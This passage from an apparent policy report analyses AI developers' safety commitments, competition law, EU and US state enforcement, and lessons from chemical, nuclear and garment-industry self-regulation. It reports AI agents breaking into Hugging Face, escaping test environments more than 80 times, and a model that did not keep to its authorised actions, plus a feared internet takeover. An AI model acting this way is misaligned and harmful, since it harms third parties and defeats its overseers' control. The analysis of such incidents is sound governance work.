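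Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Changing the structure instead at least lets readers see that the promise has changed.

### OpenAI's right to loosen

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) covers cases where a rival develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

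OpenAI's argument assumes that the rival's model raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm, because a criminal they block can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI may therefore relax its safeguards if doing so hardly changes the overall risk.

This argument is plausible for misuse but much weaker for models that cause harm on their own. A rival's poor controls do not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into somebody's network. If OpenAI is careless too, its agents become a second source of break-ins.

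The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also lets developers weaken their safeguards a lot when the rival's are weak. If D's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and the other developers' rate 8, A, B and C could all drop to 4 and remain more protective than D. If D then fell to 1, they could drop to 2. The condition on overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve frameworks they scored measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

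But OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix when the evidence about rivals is unclear, because OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place while Anthropic's duties to delay do not take effect.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the old policy as depending on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and calls the change to a conditional policy "massive".

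*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so because of rivals' conduct. But the paper also acknowledges that readers could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly, by changing the text and explaining why, so this was a revision and not a breach. The critics still have a good argument, because Anthropic removed the general rule to prepare for a problem that an exception already covered. The old footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless rival made them pointless, and Version 3.0 acknowledges that the situation Anthropic feared, in which one developer pauses while others advance without strong safeguards,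 "has not yet arisen".

The Future of Life Institute, whose expert panel had found that four developers weakened or voided their pause pledges, has called for a reversal. A restored unilateral promise would not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could revise it again, so outsiders would have less reason to rely on it than they had in 2023. The change may also affect other developers, since existing commitments already weaken far more often than they get stronger. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

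### Proposals to slow down together

Less than seven months after version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow down together, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company employees. Such a letter can pressure employers but cannot commit them to anything.

Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not propose halting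 training.

His plan begins with the embedded-evaluator pledge. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of a step the industry could take. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to complete agreed alignment checks before developing or releasing it further. Several companies could jointly commit to this checkpoint, with the same trigger for all of them. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or how far they let AI improve AI.

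*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. The global step would need cooperation from the United States and China, and both governments reacted badly. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

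The agreements announced since then, including the White House accord and the US–China incident channel, set no limit on the pace of development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers.

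Whether a joint agreement would protect the leading companies from competition depends on its details. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would slow the leaders and help others catch up. Requiring every developer to pay for teams of evaluators would favour companies that can easily afford them. The agreement could avoid much of this problem by tying its duties to capability, so that a small company would face them only if it built a frontier model.

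### Why competition law stands in the way

Under the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, courts normally weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, a test called the *rule of reason*. But some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court rules against them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output.

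The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the court classed it as a per se violation, a safety motive would probably not be a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in a 1978 case that the firm cites, in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and AI developers would have to make much the same argument about competing on speed.

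The firm notes that a court would view a joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. This arrangement would be easier to defend, but it would lack the common limit that a pacing agreement is meant to set. An existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. A US government waiver would not settle the matter abroad, because EU competition law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development".

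The four forms of commitment carry different legal risks. A unilateral promise, with or without a reserved right to loosen it, is the least risky because a company can make it without talking to a rival. A published promise to slow down if others do is riskier, because a court might infer an agreement if competitors answered with matching promises. A joint promise is the riskiest, but with a minimum-participation rule it also best survives D's refusal to sign.

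Amodei acknowledges the problem and, in a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei's preferred method, regulation of all American frontier companies, does not depend on an exemption. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he writes that it would be most effective because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A law could also bind D, at least if D were an American company, and the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

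### A model that OpenAI held back alone

In late September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No agreement with competitors required OpenAI to do this, so the decision is evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never hold back a release.

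This was a relatively easy case, however, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest and public safety both favored holding the model back. The company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and another incident could have been unusually damaging. In the repeated game, releasing the model may have had a lower payoff than holding it back, even before counting any punishment by rivals.

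A harder test would come if a company's model worked well for paying customers but endangered other people, and a competitor was about to release an equally good one. The argument for joint promises depends on situations like that. A company deciding whether to delay its own model also cannot rely much on OpenAI's restraint, because OpenAI can release GPT-6.1 Astra without asking or telling its rivals.

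## Legal enforcement of safety commitments

A law binds every developer it covers, whatever rivals do, and no developer can amend it alone. Legislatures have begun to give legal force to promises that were originally voluntary. The European Union lets developers follow a code to show that they comply with a statute. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Illinois will require independent audits. Older laws against misleading consumers also apply to a company that claims to be more careful than it is.

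### The European code and the statute behind it

Since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes methods for complying with the Act, which the Act itself leaves open. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until official technical standards exist. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a developer that does not sign must satisfy the European Commission in some other way. A signatory that skips an evaluation described in the code loses its simplest defence, but the Commission still has to establish a breach of the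 Act.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. A case might start with an incident report, an alert from the Act's scientific panel, or a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Officials can demand documents and evaluate the model themselves or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. They can then request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or withdraw the model from the market.

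The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request, refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information. The Commission can therefore punish obstruction without proving that a model is dangerous. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

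### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that covers required topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the dangers of using models internally. The developer decides most of what it promises on each topic, but must then keep those promises.

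The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. A company can defend such a statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, can send the Attorney General its evidence but cannot sue under this law. The state also learns of problems from developers, which must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers.

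A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, about every 18 minutes. The European maximum of 3% would cost it $900 million, or eleven days' revenue. If the developer could gain $200 million by releasing a model a month early, the maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were at least 22%. The California penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents, which may worry it more than the penalty.

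A company that makes a material modification to its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. Zhu points out that the statute does not define "material modification", so companies first judge which changes count. They may also be able to choose which document the law covers. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu found that the compliance framework's clause on revisions follows the Californian wording almost exactly. If only that document is Anthropic's framework for legal purposes, the company could drop a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the thirty-day publication requirement.

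### New York's penalties and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet enforceable in early December 2026. Its final text follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

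Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An attorney general usually investigates a company only after an incident, a complaint or a news report. A yearly audit takes place even if nobody suspects anything, which raises the chance of discovering a breach that has gone unnoticed.

How much an audit finds depends on what the auditor may examine. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which draws on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. An annual audit would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or the report's redactions are justified. Khan suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version of the report with a regulator, who could check both.

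The audits also need qualified auditors, but Khan notes that no certified body of assessors exists yet. California enacted laws in 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois's own audits begin in just over a year.

### Misleading claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertises "every model independently tested" but skips the tests could break this rule, even if no statute requires the tests.

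The FTC usually begins by demanding documents and testimony. It can then bring a case before its own administrative judge or a federal court, or settle in return for a binding order. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but its orders normally last twenty years, and each violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

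The FTC's investigation of AI companies began in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover marketing materials and privacy claims as well as incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Requests for testimony from senior executives will reportedly follow. The demands are not accusations of wrongdoing, and such inquiries can take years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's AI task force, whose stated purpose includes keeping America ahead. That gives outsiders some reason to doubt how hard he will press the leading American developers.

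California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

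The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves its claims, OpenAI could be penalized over assurances that no regulator had required it to make. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

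California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, an injunction, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The size of the penalty depends mostly on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In a California case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, that method left Johnson & Johnson with a $302 million penalty after its appeal in 2022.

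In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could also order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement might leave much of that evidence private.

| Law | Who can act | Main powers | Maximum financial penalty |
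|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demand documents, evaluate models, request changes or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State Attorney General | Sue for penalties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State Attorney General | Sue for penalties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
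| California's unfair-competition law | State Attorney General and some local prosecutors | Seek court orders and the return of money | $2,500 per violation |
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | FTC | Demand evidence, seek a long-lasting order | Usually none at first; over $50,000 per violation of an order |

### A developer deletes one sentence

Suppose a developer has signed the European code and falls under all three state laws. Its framework promises that outside experts will test every frontier model before release. On 1 March 2027 the developer deletes this promise, and on 15 April it releases a model that no outsider has tested.

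In Europe, the code requires the developer to send the AI Office its updated framework, so officials can compare the two versions. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions, for example when a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This expectation still applies if the developer deletes the sentence from its framework. The Commission could ask the developer which exception applied, evaluate the model itself, and open a case under the Act if the answers were poor.

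In California, the developer has until 31 March to publish the new framework with a justification. If it meets that deadline, the deletion is lawful and the April release breaks no promise that SB 53 enforces. The developer must still disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in its report on the new model. If it had released the untested model in February, while the deleted sentence was still in force, it would have broken its own framework and risked a penalty of up to $1 million.

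A developer's justification for changing its safety framework could be vague, because SB 53 does not require a list of every change. A developer that made fifty edits might write that it had "streamlined evaluation procedures". California's Attorney General could argue in court that this was inadequate, but someone would first have to notice that a sentence had been removed. New York's Attorney General would be in much the same position.

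The Illinois audits will not have started. The current framework does not promise outside testing, so an auditor working from it in 2028 will have no such promise to check.

The FTC would have a case against a developer that ended outside testing while its website still advertised it. If the developer had removed the claim everywhere, the case would be much weaker. In 2004 the agency accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, of unfairly applying a new privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. Its customers had relied on the old policy when they handed over their data. A business that signed a long contract because of the testing pledge could make a similar argument, but a person who started using the model after the developer withdrew the pledge could not.

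Of these laws, only the European one is likely to require the developer to have its model tested by outsiders. The state laws mostly require the developer to keep its current promises and announce when they change.

### Whether federal law will displace the states

Congress could *preempt* all of the state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them. It had not done so by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

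The Trump administration has tried other ways to block state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court to block each law. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws.

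Federal pressure can stop a state bill without preempting it. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

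The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced in July 2026. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

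*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers from January. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's approach, called *floor preemption*, would need a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required an audit every two years and incident reports within 24 hours, while a state law required yearly audits but allowed 72 hours for reports. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods could give different answers.

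Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluation methods and auditors exist, developers will for a time face neither state nor federal oversight. Congress could copy definitions and penalties from SB 53, but there is no agreed measure of how close a developer is to losing control of a model.

### How law drifts

Legislators can weaken the protection a statute gives by delaying it, although they cannot remove a clause overnight as a company can from its own framework. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amending law took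 effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

European legislators openly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. But high-risk systems will keep changing for another sixteen months before the rules apply to them. A company that prepared on time spent money that its slower rivals saved, and next time it may wait to see whether the date moves again.

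In May 2026, weeks before its AI Act was to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving notice. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled by then.

Understaffing can have the same effect as a postponement. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre had the capacity to evaluate their models.

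Suppose an evaluation takes one team six weeks and the centre has two teams. They can complete about 17 evaluations a year. If five developers each release five models in a year, about eight of the 25 will reach the public without a finished evaluation, without any developer breaking the law. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. That would give the evaluation more force, but a shortage of staff would then delay safe models too.

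Regulators also depend on companies for information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Either way, four months after the break-in the state was still seeking a full list of incidents from the company it was investigating. European regulators can fine a developer for incomplete answers, which helps if officials know enough to recognise an incomplete answer.

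The dependence can extend to the tests themselves. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government centre would develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan regards this as a quick way to obtain expertise the government lacks, but thinks the government could also hire its own experts and obtain its own access to models. Because there are roughly five frontier developers to cover, she thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those run by a new private industry.

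Unclear terms cause further delay. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

### Do binding rules freeze poor standards?

Critics of regulation argue that legislators will write today's mistakes into law. For example, as algorithms improve, a model that falls below the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations may be as dangerous as the models they were set to cover. A company can correct a bad number in its framework within a day, but a legislature may need years. Rules that differ between states add to the problem. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that inconsistent requirements weigh most on smaller businesses.

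A law can avoid much of this by requiring a developer to assess its models, publish its methods, follow them, report incidents and explain changes, without naming a particular test. SB 53 largely works this way. But as the deleted sentence shows, a company that must follow its framework and may rewrite it at will can comply by promising less. The law may even encourage this, because "we may test" is safer to publish than "we will test" once a broken promise costs money.

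The European arrangement puts the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk in the statute, which is hard to change, and the methods in the code, which experts can revise more easily. The Commission judges whether a developer's own methods are good enough. This approach adapts to new technology better than a fixed test and gives a developer less freedom than SB 53 does. It also requires officials who can tell an adequate evaluation from a poor one.

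Khan adds that a body free to keep updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable companies it deals with. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. This procedure is slow, but it would let outsiders object before a testing rule was removed, whereas SB 53 lets a company explain the change up to thirty days after making it.

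The argument about frozen standards can also be made against federal preemption. Keith reports that at the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, criticised a proposed federal provision that would preempt state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If Congress chose poor rules, states could not correct them during that time, and there would be no working alternative to compare them with.

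## Industry bodies that police their own members

Firms can also write rules for their own industry and hold one another to them, an arrangement known as *industry self-regulation*. They can act without waiting for a legislature, and people who know the technology can change a rule in weeks. But the members usually fund and run the body that polices them, so they can keep it weak. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power operators and clothing brands have each maintained such an arrangement for more than ten years. The three arrangements differ in who inspects the members, who sees the results, what happens to members that fail to comply, and who outside the industry backs the rules.

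### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

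*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not set a level of pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on each other.

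A programme like this has three weaknesses. *Adverse selection* means that the worst firms have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like the others. *Moral hazard* means that a firm, once inside, can skip the work if nobody checks. *Free riding* means that a firm enjoys the industry's better reputation while others pay for it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that these problems arise because a failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry.

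Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a cleaner plant, and the improvement to the industry's reputation is worth $50 million to its members. If 180 members share the benefit equally, the company gets back less than $300,000 and has no financial reason to spend the money. A large company that received a quarter of the benefit would get $12.5 million and would go ahead alone. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example of a company with that much at stake.

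To find out what Responsible Care achieved, King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and they classed a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more.

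In 1990, firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. This fits adverse selection, but the dirtier firms may simply have joined because they had the most to learn from a programme that spreads good practice.

Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers, though they should have caught up if they had been learning. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' annual improvement. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points for firms outside the programme, but by only about 2 points for members. When they analysed plants instead of firms, members' plants sped up their cuts, but only about half as much as other plants did.

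The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise its membership and its falling pollution, even if membership had done nothing to reduce that pollution.

King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate in that test depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

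By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, its representative told the student newspaper the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Data that end in 1996 can't show whether these changes helped. The critical essay *Environmental Ethics* reports that the industry abolished the programme's public advisory panel in 2000, so outsiders lost one of their few ways to question it.

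### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. INPO sends a team to every plant about every two years. The teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, watch people at work and look for bad habits that a paper audit would miss. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

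The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers whose companies would suffer from an accident there. Rees (1994) took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from this dependence. From more than a hundred interviews, he concluded that self-regulation had transformed the safety of American plants.

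The operators also depend on one another financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant operator's own insurance covers. These *retrospective premiums*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews in its reports to Congress on the act, can now exceed $150 million for each reactor a company runs. In *Why is INPO far more effective than the NRC*, Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" that turned operators into one another's insurers. He is a commentator with a low opinion of the NRC, but the financial link he describes is real. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's secret ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost a company money.

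INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over the operators and that the NRC did not routinely rely on INPO's reports in place of its own inspections. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which shut the plant down in one case. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignores INPO knows it may then have to deal with the NRC, which is much less friendly.

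INPO's secrecy makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, because the admissions will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but it also means the public has to trust that somebody acts on what the inspectors find. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas that INPO evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Both bodies also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

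Rees's conclusion is harder to test than King and Lenox's. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. His interviews show convincingly that managers took INPO seriously, but they don't show how much of the improvement it caused. The evidence that INPO has lasted is much firmer. In May 2026, more than 46 years after INPO's founding, the NRC published *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026) on nuclear safety, which it had prepared with INPO.

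### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people, most of them garment workers. More than 220 clothing brands and retailers then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. According to the Financial Times' *Rana Plaza five years on* (2018), they made binding five-year commitments to ensure that their suppliers met safety standards and to pay prices that allowed factories to operate safely. Independent inspectors could stop the brands from buying from a dangerous factory, and a dispute with a brand could go as far as arbitration in The Hague.

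The Accord was therefore only partly an industry body. Brands pressed their suppliers, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration without waiting for a regulator. They did so twice. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, to repair more than 150 factories, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) credits the binding terms and the unions' share in running the Accord with changing how brands bought from suppliers and giving factory owners a strong reason to make repairs.

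Anyone could read the inspection report and repair plan for each factory. By the Accord's fourth regular progress report, factories had fixed 81% of the problems found in the first inspections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary. At 603 factories, at least 90% of the repairs were complete, but only 107 factories had fixed everything from the first inspections. The overall repair rate later rose to 89%, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group.

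The International Accord, which runs the successor agreement, again reports average progress of 81%, for 1,766 factories on 30 September 2026. Inspectors keep finding new problems, nearly 300,000 by that date, so the figure does not mean that the factories have got worse. In January 2026 the Accord also changed how it calculates progress, as its page on *Bangladesh factories* explains, and the older percentages are therefore not comparable.

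Safety did improve in other ways. Shortly before the final year of the first term, the Maquila Solidarity Network, one of the groups that signed as witnesses, reported that no one had died from fire, electrical or structural hazards in four years at any covered factory with a repair plan. A few months later, a boiler exploded at a covered factory and killed 13 people. The inspections had not included boilers, but they do now.

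*Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* (James, Miles and colleagues, 2018) found that private inspection can produce good results even without strong support from public regulators. The Accord did have other outside support. Unions had a reason to bring cases, and courts in the brands' home countries could enforce an arbitrator's award, so the finding need not contradict the lesson of INPO.

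The first term ended in May 2018. Many of the brands signed a three-year Transition Accord and promised to hand over inspections once Bangladesh had a credible regulator. A case in the country's High Court threatened to close the Accord's local operation sooner. *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019) records that the court postponed its hearing in late November 2018, leaving the programme's future in doubt, while more than 200 union leaders appealed for its survival. Under a compromise, a new council took over the inspections in 2020. Factory owners gained a say in how their factories are inspected, because they share control of the council with brands and unions. The brands' legal duties continued separately under the International Accord, which more than 175 companies signed in its first year. By September 2026 its Bangladesh programme covered 248 brands and retailers.

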